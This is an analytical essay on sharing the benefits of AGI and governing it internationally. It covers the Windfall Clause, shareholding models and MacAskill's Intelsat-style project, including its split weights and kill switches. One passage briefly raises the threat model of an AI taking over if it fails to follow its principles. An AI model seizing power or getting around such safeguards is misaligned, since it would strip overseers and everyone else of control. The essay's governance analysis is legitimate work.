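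The form of the subsidy affects both the risk of misuse and the developers' independence. If developers rent chips in a foreign data centre, the provider can check that nobody is training a dangerous model, but it can also cut off the developers' access. Chips in the developers' own country are harder to take away and harder to monitor. Manufacturers might eventually build controls into the chips, which would reduce the risk of misuse but also take away some of the developers' independence.

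Chips would also be of little use to a poor country without electricity, data and a reason for its engineers to stay. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. Of the AI researchers trained in India, reportedly only a fifth were still there in 2022. Even if a country met these needs, Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that a single frontier training run could need $1 billion of compute by 2027. For most countries, sharing resources would realistically mean help with adapting other people's models, which could still be worthwhile. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), addressed to the G7, argues that outside providers largely fail to meet these countries' development needs, and calls for investment and partnerships that would let them develop local solutions.

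Access to finished models would help more people sooner, because recipients would not have to pay for development. Price is one obstacle. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could also subsidise access, but they have done little of this so far. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export credit agency approved almost $8 million of financing for foreign purchases of American AI.

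Dennis and colleagues accept that benefit sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI widely enough. Prices have fallen quickly, and most of the world can download good open-weight models for free. But markets are much less likely to spread AI that widely under a monopoly.

The June 2026 ban showed how quickly a supplier can withdraw access. Sharing the weights would prevent that, but nobody could then recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a middle option for states that take part in a US-led project. The project would transfer the model to a licensed operator in each participating country, and the operator would sell access to local users. Inspectors would watch for copying and for changes that gave the model dangerous capabilities, as nuclear inspectors watch for diverted plutonium. The leader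 couldn't cut a country off just by closing its account, though it could refuse to supply the next version. A thief would also have more places to steal the weights from.

Money is the least dangerous of the three to share and the most flexible, since recipients can spend it on AI or on something they need more. But someone has to decide who gets it. Payments to governments may go missing, while payments to households mean foreigners decide how to distribute income in another country.

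Dennis and colleagues point out that a broken promise can be worse than no promise. A country that had planned its budget around the leader's payments, or closed its own AI programme because it expected access to a better one, would be more vulnerable if the benefits stopped. One protection is to give an asset instead of an annual payment. For example, a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. To stop those payments, the leader would have to interfere with the fund's property, whereas it can end an aid programme by leaving it out of the next budget.

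*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in December 2025, treats preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities as part of benefit sharing, alongside redistribution and technology transfer. This gives poorer countries something to offer, because the leader has an interest in how they guard the technology. It also gives the leader a respectable reason to refuse to share, particularly if it alone decides which capabilities are dangerous.

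A companion piece, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), proposed that India use its February 2026 AI summit to promote shared public models and datasets, patent pools, and coalitions of countries with the same practical needs, such as computing or a reliable grid. Patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together, have helped poor countries get cheaper medicines. They would probably help less with frontier AI, where companies rely heavily on secrecy, because a licence is worth little to someone who doesn't know the method it covers.

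### The Windfall Clause

Companies could promise to share money before they have it. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a binding contract under which an AI company would give away part of its profits if they became extremely large relative to world output. The rates work like income tax brackets, so each applies only to the profits that fall within its bracket. In the illustrative version, the company owes:

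- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output
- 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%
- 20% on profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% on anything above 10%.

Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% on the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

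The effect of that money would depend on who received it. If the world had ten billion people by then and they shared it equally, each would get about $49 a year. If it all went to 700 million people, roughly the number now in extreme poverty, each would get about $700 a year, or $1.90 a day. That would nearly double the income of someone living on about $2 a day.

The clause takes a much larger share from a company that dominates the world economy.

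| Profits as a share of world output | Amount owed as a share of world output | Amount owed as a share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 50% | 21.8% | 44% |

But the clause applies to each company separately, and a national AGI monopoly might consist of several. One company with profits worth 5% of world output would owe about 0.81% of world output. Five companies with profits of 1% each would owe 0.045% in total, an eighteenth as much, even though the leading country would have earned the same amount. Competition between the companies might offset some of this shortfall by lowering prices abroad. If the government ran the project itself, there might be no profits, and the clause would need some other measure of the windfall.

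The promise is supposed to be easy to make because a windfall is unlikely. In an earlier paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) consider a company with a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit and assume that, if it made that profit, it would owe the same amount every year for ever. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost of signing is about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The low expected cost also matters legally, because American courts generally judge a company's decision by what its directors could expect when they made it.

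The same calculation suggests that companies should have signed years ago. If the chance of a windfall were 20%, the expected cost would be about $13 billion, and it would be higher if the windfall were likely to come well before 2060. Shareholders therefore have more reason to object as AGI gets closer. OpenAI has already dropped a similar commitment. It originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit. By early 2025, as Dennis and colleagues note, it was reportedly planning to give up this model to attract investment, and it removed the cap in its restructuring that October.

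Some theoretical work supports the idea that companies would sign a Windfall Clause and stay in it. Bova, Mueller and Harack (2021) model firms competing to build transformative AI and find that they benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios. Firms join more often when the competition is more dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw, even after learning each other's capabilities. But a competitor supports the clause partly because it might still lose, and that reason disappears once it has won.

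### Could anyone make the winner pay?

In a 2020 critique later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike argued that a company that stood to lose trillions of dollars would have reason to spend almost that much looking for a loophole in the clause. The lawyers drafting the clause have to work beforehand, on a tiny budget. If they spend $10 million to protect a $10 trillion payment, the company can spend almost a million times as much to avoid it.

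Leike admits these numbers are made up, and they are far larger than the payment in the worked example. But a company that owed $488 billion could still outspend a $10 million defence by almost 50,000 to one. Leike's most lopsided historical case is a libel suit that McDonald's brought against two campaigners in 1990. The company allegedly spent several million dollars and the campaigners about £30,000, a ratio well below 1,000 to one. One reader replied that extra spending on lawyers must eventually stop helping, because the judge and the evidence matter too. That seems right for an ordinary trial with a clear contract, but a company with trillions of dollars could also spend money on changing the law.

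Even if a court sided with the recipients, it might not be able to help them much. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a study of the clause under English law, finds many situations in which courts could not order the special remedies that a breach would call for, and concludes that this could make the agreement practically unenforceable. A supplement, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, treats this as a serious flaw in the proposal.

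O'Keefe and colleagues anticipate some of this. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the recipients' legal fees, and giving the recipients a stake in the company. Recipients might also get access to any AI that would help the company in court. But they concede that the rule of law might not hold against one of the most powerful organisations in the world.

None of these measures would bind the company's government, which could tax the windfall before the company paid anyone, or forbid payments to countries it disliked. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend that a fair global tax replace the clause, but that the clause stay in force under a badly designed national tax, because most of the money from a national tax would stay in the leading state. But a contract can't stop a government that wants the money from taking it. The clause also doesn't change who controls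 the AI, so a government that let the company pay could still decide which countries may use the company's models.

### Buying shares in an AGI company

In the open global investment model that Nick Bostrom proposed in 2025, people and governments all over the world would own shares in the company that builds AGI. The company would follow its home government's safety rules and have stronger internal oversight than an ordinary corporation. There could be one such company or several. Even rivals of a company's home country could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any single country. Bostrom thinks today's system already roughly resembles the model, which makes it easier to reach than a new international organisation.

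Profits and votes need not go together. Bostrom imagines three classes of share, each with a claim on the profits:

- Class A shares carry one vote each, and anyone in the world might be able to buy them.
- Class B shares carry 10 votes, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI might be allowed to buy them.
- Class C shares carry 1,000 votes. The same restriction could apply, and they could go to important parties when the company is founded.

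Foreigners might own most of the company and have almost no say in it. As an illustration, if the company issued 900 Class A shares, 90 Class B and 10 Class C, with equal profits per share, Class A holders would get 90% of the profits and under 8% of the votes, while Class C holders would get 1% of the profits and about 85% of the votes.

The model relies on property rights to protect these investors. Countries have long-established laws against confiscating shares, and Bostrom thinks these may be more robust than new rules invented for AGI. If powerful people in many countries, including the leading state, owned part of the company, they would also have personal reasons to oppose nationalisation. The home government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. The company could put some of its data centres abroad, where other governments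 might seize them if the home government broke its promise.

Foreign shareholding protects income better than it protects access to the models. The American order of June 2026 didn't confiscate shares, so a foreign investor could have kept their shares and future dividends while losing the use of the company's best models. Bostrom accepts that the home government could still block sales, and that rivals might continue their own AGI projects for this reason. Property rights would also come under much more strain than usual if the company became worth more than the rest of the economy.

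One objection is that poor people can't buy shares. Bostrom replies that a project the US government owned on behalf of its citizens would be even more unequal, because it would leave out about 96% of the world's population. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Worldwide share ownership has a Gini of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.96 for a project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else. Taxes on dividends would spread the gains from shares further, and charities or governments could invest for people who have no savings.

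The comparison shows the share model could be less unequal than national ownership if the national project gave foreigners nothing. A national project that gave 5% of its income to the world's poorest people might do more for them than listing shares on a stock exchange would. Someone in Malawi with no savings gets nothing from the right to invest, and the Malawian government has little money to invest on their behalf.

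A country that buys shares in an AGI company at a fair price gives up something of equal value, so it ends up richer than it otherwise would have only if the company does better than other investors expected. Norway can treat such shares as insurance against missing out on AGI. For Malawi to have the same insurance, someone would have to give it the shares, preferably before they became expensive.

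### What would the leader get out of it?

Some of the leader's citizens would want to share because other people need help. AI companies express a similar motive in their founding statements, such as OpenAI's charter, which begins with "broadly distributed benefits". Altruism is the only motive that would direct most of the money to the poorest countries, which have the least to give in return.

Sharing can also make the leader's position look more legitimate. People who benefit from AGI are less likely to support a boycott or a hostile alliance, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might offer limited benefits even to rivals, to reassure them that it would respect their basic interests. The United States already helps rivals on a small scale when both sides benefit. For example, it shares data on orbiting objects with other governments, including China's, to prevent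 satellite collisions.

Companies already have a commercial motive to share AI abroad. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have a $1 billion digital programme in Kenya, which includes a laboratory for local AI developers. Investments like this create customers and help keep Chinese competitors out. But foreign customers matter less as the leader's share of world output grows. If the rest of the world produced only 1% of world output, even a company that captured every foreign sale would add little to what it earned at home.

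The leader might also pay other countries to accept limits on their own AI. In the example from RAND's model of the race, winning was worth 100 and losing 20, and a country gained 20 by accelerating alone. If the extra danger takes away 15, both countries race. But if they credibly agree that the winner will give the loser 20, winning is worth 80 and losing 40. This halves the gain from accelerating alone to 10, which is less than the 15 lost to the danger. Neither country then has a reason to start racing, and if both hold back, each still expects 60 on average.

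Sharing technology could intensify a race. Dennis and colleagues cite research by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which some kinds of sharing do this by bringing a country that was too far behind to bother competing close enough to try. This is a good reason to share money or medicines with a rival before sharing anything it could use to train a better model.

Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the Windfall Clause report, has proposed a bargain of this sort called Chips for Peace. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, states would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them. The export controls depend on the United States and its allies controlling the supply of chips. A poor country with no frontier developers would give up little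 by accepting, because it couldn't develop frontier AI anyway, so the leader needn't offer it very much. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that AI misuse in such countries could threaten rich countries too, which gives the leader a more selfish reason to include them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more openly strategic proposal in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its lead in AI by scaling up quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy. He hoped that even its main adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

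Amodei still favours a coalition of democracies, but his emphasis seems to have moved towards regulation. According to Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for binding rules under which frontier models, like aircraft, would have to be independently tested before release, and for a coalition of democracies to coordinate regulation internationally. The institute finds the coalition proposal the least convincing part of the essay, because Amodei repeatedly compares AI to nuclear weapons but largely ignores the institutions that states built to control them.

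A coalition that shares benefits in return for support will choose partners that are useful to it. In the 2024 version, a country with chip factories or votes in an important international body would get a better offer than one with a malaria problem. Wiaterek and Snoeij worry that advocates who appeal to American interests in this way may achieve something in the short run but further concentrate power in the United States and China. They suggest looking for countries that could demand better terms for everyone. Their main example is India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025.

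Any such bargain also has to last after the leader has got what it wanted. If other countries give up their AI programmes in exchange for future payments, the leader may be able to stop paying without consequences. Those countries would be safer if the leader handed over part of the benefits first, or if both sides acted in small, reversible steps. A fund outside the leader's territory could also hold assets that the leader would lose if it broke the agreement. These safeguards work better while other countries can still hurt the leader.

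### What foreign aid and COVAX suggest

Foreign aid is the closest thing to a test of how much rich countries give when they don't have to. The United Nations has long asked them to give 0.7% of national income. In 2023, only five of the 31 OECD countries that Dennis and colleagues count gave more than that. The United States gave about 0.24%, and in 2025 it closed its main aid agency, USAID. These countries could have afforded to give another half a per cent of income, so being able to afford to share isn't enough to make a country do it.

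If a leader with 99% of world output gave away 0.24% of it, everyone else's income would rise by about 24%. If it gave away 0.7%, the rise would be about 69%. Even an ungenerous superpower could therefore make a large difference if it kept giving the same percentage as it got richer. But it might not, because it might base its giving on what recipients need and decide that a much smaller percentage was enough.

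The Marshall Plan shows that a leading state can be more generous when it has a strategic reason. From 1948, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion over four years, equal to roughly 5% of one year's US output. It wanted prosperous trading partners and allies against the Soviet Union. An AGI monopolist that had already outgrown its rivals would need either much less.

COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, tested whether countries would share a product their own citizens urgently wanted. Its organisers, who included the World Health Organization and the vaccine alliance Gavi, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. They did not reach one billion until mid-January 2022, and the total was close to two billion when COVAX closed at the end of 2023.

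Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, so they were ahead of COVAX in the queue. COVAX also depended heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government held back exports to vaccinate its own people, and COVAX didn't receive doses from the company again until November. COVAX still saved many lives, but much of what it had promised arrived after the most dangerous period.

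Model weights are easier to share than vaccines, because giving somebody a copy doesn't leave anyone else without one. Chips are more like doses, because when compute is scarce, serving a clinic in Kenya means serving somebody in the leading state a little later. The leading state's government would face the same pressure India's did. Delay could also do more harm than it did in the pandemic. In an economy that doubled every year, a payment fixed in dollars that arrived two years late would be worth only a quarter as much relative to the leader's output. Payments promised as a percentage, as in the Windfall Clause, would at least grow with the economy.

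## Should several countries build and govern AGI together?

A country that receives money or model access from the leading state still has no vote on what that state does with its AGI. It could get one by joining the project as a part-owner before anybody builds AGI. The most detailed recent plan for such a project comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought. He modelled it on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites.

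### How an AGI project could become a world government

MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar think the ownership of the first AGI project matters because that project might end up governing the world, even if nobody set out to make it do so. Their argument, in Forethought's note on AGI and world government, has five steps:

1. Developers learn to build an AGI that reliably follows the principles they give it.
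2. Somebody has to choose those principles and settle the cases they don't cover. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and every system it went on to build.
3. A large intelligence explosion turns the AGI into superintelligence.
4. Unless other countries act quickly, this gives the project a decisive strategic advantage.
5. The board can then decide what happens to everybody else, including whether to give any power back.

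If the first step fails, the AI might take over. A reader of *Thoughts on AGI and World Government*, the LessWrong version of the note, thinks human rule wouldn't last even if that step succeeded, because the people in charge could soon make themselves superhuman too. The third and fourth steps need an intelligence explosion that is fast, long-lasting, and mostly independent of outside suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar say only that nobody can rule this out. They accept that progress might hit bottlenecks or competitors might soon catch up.

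A joint project would be harder to stop than a national one. Other countries might restrain a national project by withholding chip-making equipment or threatening war, but a joint project could include the countries that make the equipment and would have fewer enemies. Joint ownership therefore makes a world government somewhat more likely. MacAskill and Hadshar favour a joint project anyway, because they expect it to make a world dictatorship less likely.

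They illustrate this with a very simple model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If the leaders of four countries had to collude, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

The multiplication assumes that the four leaders' intentions are independent, but authoritarian movements often spread from one country to another. Suppose that a quarter of the time each leader has a 60% chance of wanting autocracy, and that otherwise the chance is about 7%. Each leader's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that all four want autocracy is now about 3%, roughly twenty times higher than if their intentions were independent. The model also doesn't specify how many governments would have to collude, which depends on the project's voting rules.

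### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. COMSAT, the company Congress created for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any other country had signed an agreement. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), allies put no substantial pressure on Washington to share. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they didn't have the technology.

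The main motive was the Cold War. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The answer was a moon landing and a global satellite system. Officials wanted developing countries to receive American broadcasts and stay out of the communist bloc. They also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build its own network, mainly for the profitable traffic with Europe. Imposing a system on other countries would have made poor propaganda, and the United States needed their agreement on ground stations and radio frequencies anyway.

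The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the satellite network, and the United States started with 60.1%. New members would dilute this, but never below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American consent. Important decisions needed 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If a deadlock over matters such as budgets or launches lasted 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, and Europe could no longer block the decision. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

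Washington got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and moved management of the network from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. Intelsat had covered every continent in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing, and by 1973 a Soviet rival was still small.

Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Competition from cables and regional satellites had forced down its prices in rich countries, and its rules required it to charge poor countries the same low prices. Rich members no longer wanted to support this, and with the Cold War over, the United States had less need to win poor countries' goodwill. This is a discouraging precedent for outsiders, because the leading country became less generous once it had no rival.

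### Would the bargain work for AGI?

In some ways, a deal on AGI should be easier to reach than the one on satellites. The gains from AGI could be so large that even a small share would be worth having. The United States also needs its allies more than it did in 1964, since it can't make the most advanced chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But Forethought notes that Europe's weakness was one reason the Intelsat talks took only two years, and stronger allies might hold out for better terms.

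Military use is a bigger obstacle. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secrets, whereas the same AGI could run a hospital and plan a war. Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, which the United States would be very unlikely to do with AGI. One suggestion, made in a reply to readers of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum, is to give founding members only encrypted pieces of the model weights. Another obstacle is that private companies own most of the chips and do most of the research today, whereas the US government developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled every American launcher.

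The hardest difference to get around is how the leading country expects its lead to change. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States gave up influence it would probably have lost anyway. A government that expects an intelligence explosion expects its lead to grow. It might still promise to renegotiate, but would have much less reason to keep the promise.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

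In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes a project with nine founding countries. Five already share secrets as members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later, and leaves out China because he presumes the United States wouldn't accept it as a founder.

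| Who holds the equity | Share | Do they vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Other buyers, in stages | 23% | Countries yes, companies and individuals no |

The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build AGI. MacAskill uses a stricter definition than usual, under which AGI must also do the work more cheaply than people. Outside the project, members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations only if the project gave permission and the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. Countries that didn't join but kept to the same limit would be in good standing and would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project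 would shut all other countries out of AI-related trade.

Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

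### Who would win the votes?

With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone and block any decision it opposed. Major decisions, such as choosing the AI's principles, releasing a model, or deciding whether a country is in good standing, would need the support of two-thirds of both the votes and the founders (at least six of the nine). Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains this arrangement by arguing that allies can provide most of the benefits of a joint project even if they influence only a few decisions.

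The founders together hold 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point more than they need. They could outvote all the other countries if they agreed, but if a founder with more than a third of a percentage point dissented, the rest would need support from non-founders.

These calculations assume that all equity counts towards the total, including companies' shares, which carry no votes. If the project excluded those shares, the United States would control a much larger percentage of the total.

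| What counts towards the total | American share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All equity | 52% |
| All except 23% bought by companies | 67.5% |
| All except those shares and the 10% for countries in good standing | 77.6% |

In the second and third cases, the United States alone would have two-thirds of the votes once companies had bought 22 of the 23 percentage points, or just 12 if the reserved 10% carried no votes either. The same problem would arise at the start if unsold shares didn't count, because the project would sell the 23% in stages.

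The only remaining check on major decisions would then be the rule that six founders must agree. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes that rule, but his draft treaty leaves it out. The omission may be an oversight, but a treaty with both flaws would let the United States rewrite the AI's principles, or the treaty itself, without any other country's support. Counting companies' shares in the total would fix this but could make decisions very hard to reach. If companies held the whole 23% and the 10% carried no votes, a major decision would need nearly every founder's support.

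### Would the United States join?

Washington would keep most of the control, and MacAskill thinks it would also gain foreign talent, a secure supply of chips and help with the cost. The help with costs has limited value because members invest in proportion to their equity, so the United States would give up at least as large a share of the profits as the share of the costs it avoided. If the other members paid for the 10% share held by countries in good standing, the United States would provide about 58% of the money for 52% of the profits. Cost-sharing would matter mainly if the project became too expensive for one country. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he wants the project to spend several times more than anyone otherwise would.

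Access to chips is a better reason to join. Members could promise to sell the most advanced chips only to the project, which a purely American programme could not arrange. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China or start a rival project, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

MacAskill thinks such threats would become more plausible if American leaders expected an intelligence explosion, because their allies would then fear losing everything. But the same belief would make sole control of AGI look more valuable to the United States, so it is hard to say whether Washington would become more willing to bargain or more determined to build AGI alone.

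Recent American policy points mostly towards going it alone. The order that cut off Anthropic's best models in June 2026 made no exception for any of the eight proposed partners. But IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that in October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to speed up science with AI and give researchers more access to computing. This shows some interest in working together, though it falls far short of giving foreign governments a vote on how a frontier model behaves.

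### Could the safeguards stop an American takeover?

MacAskill designed the split weights and kill switches in case the United States seized the data centres after the project had built AGI. Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than a running one. To run a model, a data centre has to decrypt the weights, at least inside its chips, and a state that controlled the building would have a good chance of copying them.

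The split might still deter a takeover in another way. If any six founders can decrypt the weights, the eight allies can do so without the United States. They would also have about half of the project's chips, so the United States might face a rival with the same AI. That prospect would deter it less if it had secretly trained a better model, or if its army could seize the other data centres too.

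If each founder had a kill switch for the whole project, each could in effect veto anything the project did, and a hacker would need to fool only one of nine governments to shut it down. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this. He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own, so the American chips would survive a dispute.

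The founders would also choose the AI's principles, and under the draft treaty these should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. These principles would protect the allies only while the United States can't retrain or replace the AI. Davidson's plan for superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries has the same limitation.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal auditors and a division that plans for emergencies, including insider attempts to seize power. Such teams could notice a takeover early but couldn't stop one by themselves. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks what would stop a central project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power". MacAskill's safeguards would probably make a takeover slower and easier to see, which would help while the allies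 could still respond, but they offer little protection against a country that already has superintelligence.

### Is a club of rich democracies legitimate?

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. MacAskill calls this arrangement "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision.

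He and Hadshar also argue that including more countries matters less than it seems. Representing a hundred million people instead of one ruler multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million. Going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. They care about this number because they want decision-makers with a variety of moral views, so that at least some are thoughtful and they can compromise with each other. They add that even a world democracy wouldn't represent most of those the decisions will affect, who are animals, digital minds or people not yet born.

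Counting in factors of ten implies, strangely, that going from one ruler to a council of ten would matter as much as going from 800 million people to eight billion. It also does little to support a joint project, because the United States alone has about 340 million people and the eight partners add barely a third of one factor of ten. The case for including them therefore has to depend on their ability to prevent a dictatorship, which is only as strong as the safeguards.

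The number of people represented is also a poor measure of how varied their views are. A thousand people from all over the world might well hold a wider range of views than 760 million people in nine rich countries. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could be small and still include views from countries that are not among MacAskill's founders. But it would have no army or data centres, so governments would have to choose to obey it.

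Representation also protects people's interests. If the founders had to divide up resources in space, more than seven billion people would have nobody to negotiate for them. MacAskill's draft includes a promise to give them a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", but the founders would decide what was fair.

MacAskill and Hadshar's most controversial argument is that a wider democracy might be more authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries that they cite, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. This is a reason for caution, but someone who wants a strong leader at home doesn't necessarily want a foreign one to rule the world. Governments that each favoured their own strongman might also block one another.

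Outsiders could do quite well financially. Half of the reserved 10% goes to countries in equal amounts and half according to population. Suppose the project made $100 trillion a year in profit, a little less than the world now produces. Malawi would get about $39 billion, or $1,800 per person, roughly three times its present income per head. The equal half would favour tiny countries absurdly. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get over $2 million per person.

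Political influence would be much scarcer. Valdia, the imaginary country that depends on a foreign licence for its AI, would need to stay on good terms with nine governments instead of one. It would be somewhat safer, because the United States would need five allies to cut it off if the founders' rule held. But the nine could still agree to cut it off, and Valdia couldn't outvote them.

### How the alternatives compare

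Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go further than MacAskill in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They propose a secure institution, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, that would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit, and make cloud companies enforce the ban. MAGIC would first work on specific scientific problems, such as curing cancer, and move on to general AI only once it could show that its systems were safe.

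Any country could join MAGIC and share the benefits, although security might restrict who could do the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to it. Agreement has become harder since 2023, because many models now in everyday use took far more than 10²⁴ operations to train. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member, so it would be unusual for a state to want one.

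A project under the United Nations would have the best claim to represent everyone and would be more likely to include China. But a permanent member of the Security Council might be able to block it, and it would give authoritarian governments more power. The United States kept the UN out of the Intelsat talks for similar reasons, expecting the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote each. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that proposals for an international monopoly face some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy.

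| Option | Feasibility | Concentration of power | Racing | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-only government project | Fairly high, if Washington wants it | Highest | Less between American labs, perhaps more with China | Depend on American goodwill |
| Regulated private companies | Highest, as it is closest to the present | Lower, if several companies stay close | Continues, though regulation could slow it | Can choose between suppliers, but have no vote |
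| Intelsat for AGI | Low unless American politics change | High, with some checks on the US | Less among members, perhaps more with China | Money and promises, but little influence |
| UN-led project | Very low | High, but many countries share control | Low if the US and China join | Most likely to have a real say |
| MAGIC | Very low | Very high within one institution | Low if everyone obeys the ban | Can join and share the benefits |

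China's response is the main uncertainty about how a joint project would affect racing. Pooling the allies' chips could give MacAskill's project a longer lead and more time to work on safety. But Forethought warned in a 2024 note that China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the weights. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence now, and think that American talk of a race could start one. MacAskill would let China buy voting shares, but China would have to give up independent frontier training and could never outvote the founders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on restricting AI, instead begins with a council of the United States and China that can act only by consensus. This treats China as an equal, but it also lets either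 country block any decision.

Forethought's researchers disagree about whether to centralise at all. According to the 2024 note, one Western project would probably be worse than several, though this is a very uncertain guess. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to keep up with each other, so people elsewhere get better access, and rivals have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct. In 2026 MacAskill tentatively preferred an international project, though he had become more hesitant since first writing the plan. He and Hadshar still expect the US government to take over a private AGI project, hurriedly and without its allies.

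The case for a joint project depends largely on that prediction. If Washington is going to take control, other countries would be better off with a share and a few votes than with neither. If it stays out and several companies remain close competitors, outsiders might do better to keep buying from whoever offers the best terms. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* presents Bostrom's shareholding plan as more practical than an Intelsat-style project if AGI is close. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, moves furthest from a single joint project. It would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier, while delaying superintelligence until 2040. No single project would then be able to govern the world, but the United States and China would both have to accept the delay.

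## Which international agreements could bind the leading states?

Governments that refuse to build AGI together might still accept common limits on what each of them builds. The United States would give up less this way than in a joint project, since it would keep its own companies, model weights and data centres. Other countries would want to know whether any such agreement restrains the leading states, gives everyone else information or a vote, and gives them a share of the gains.

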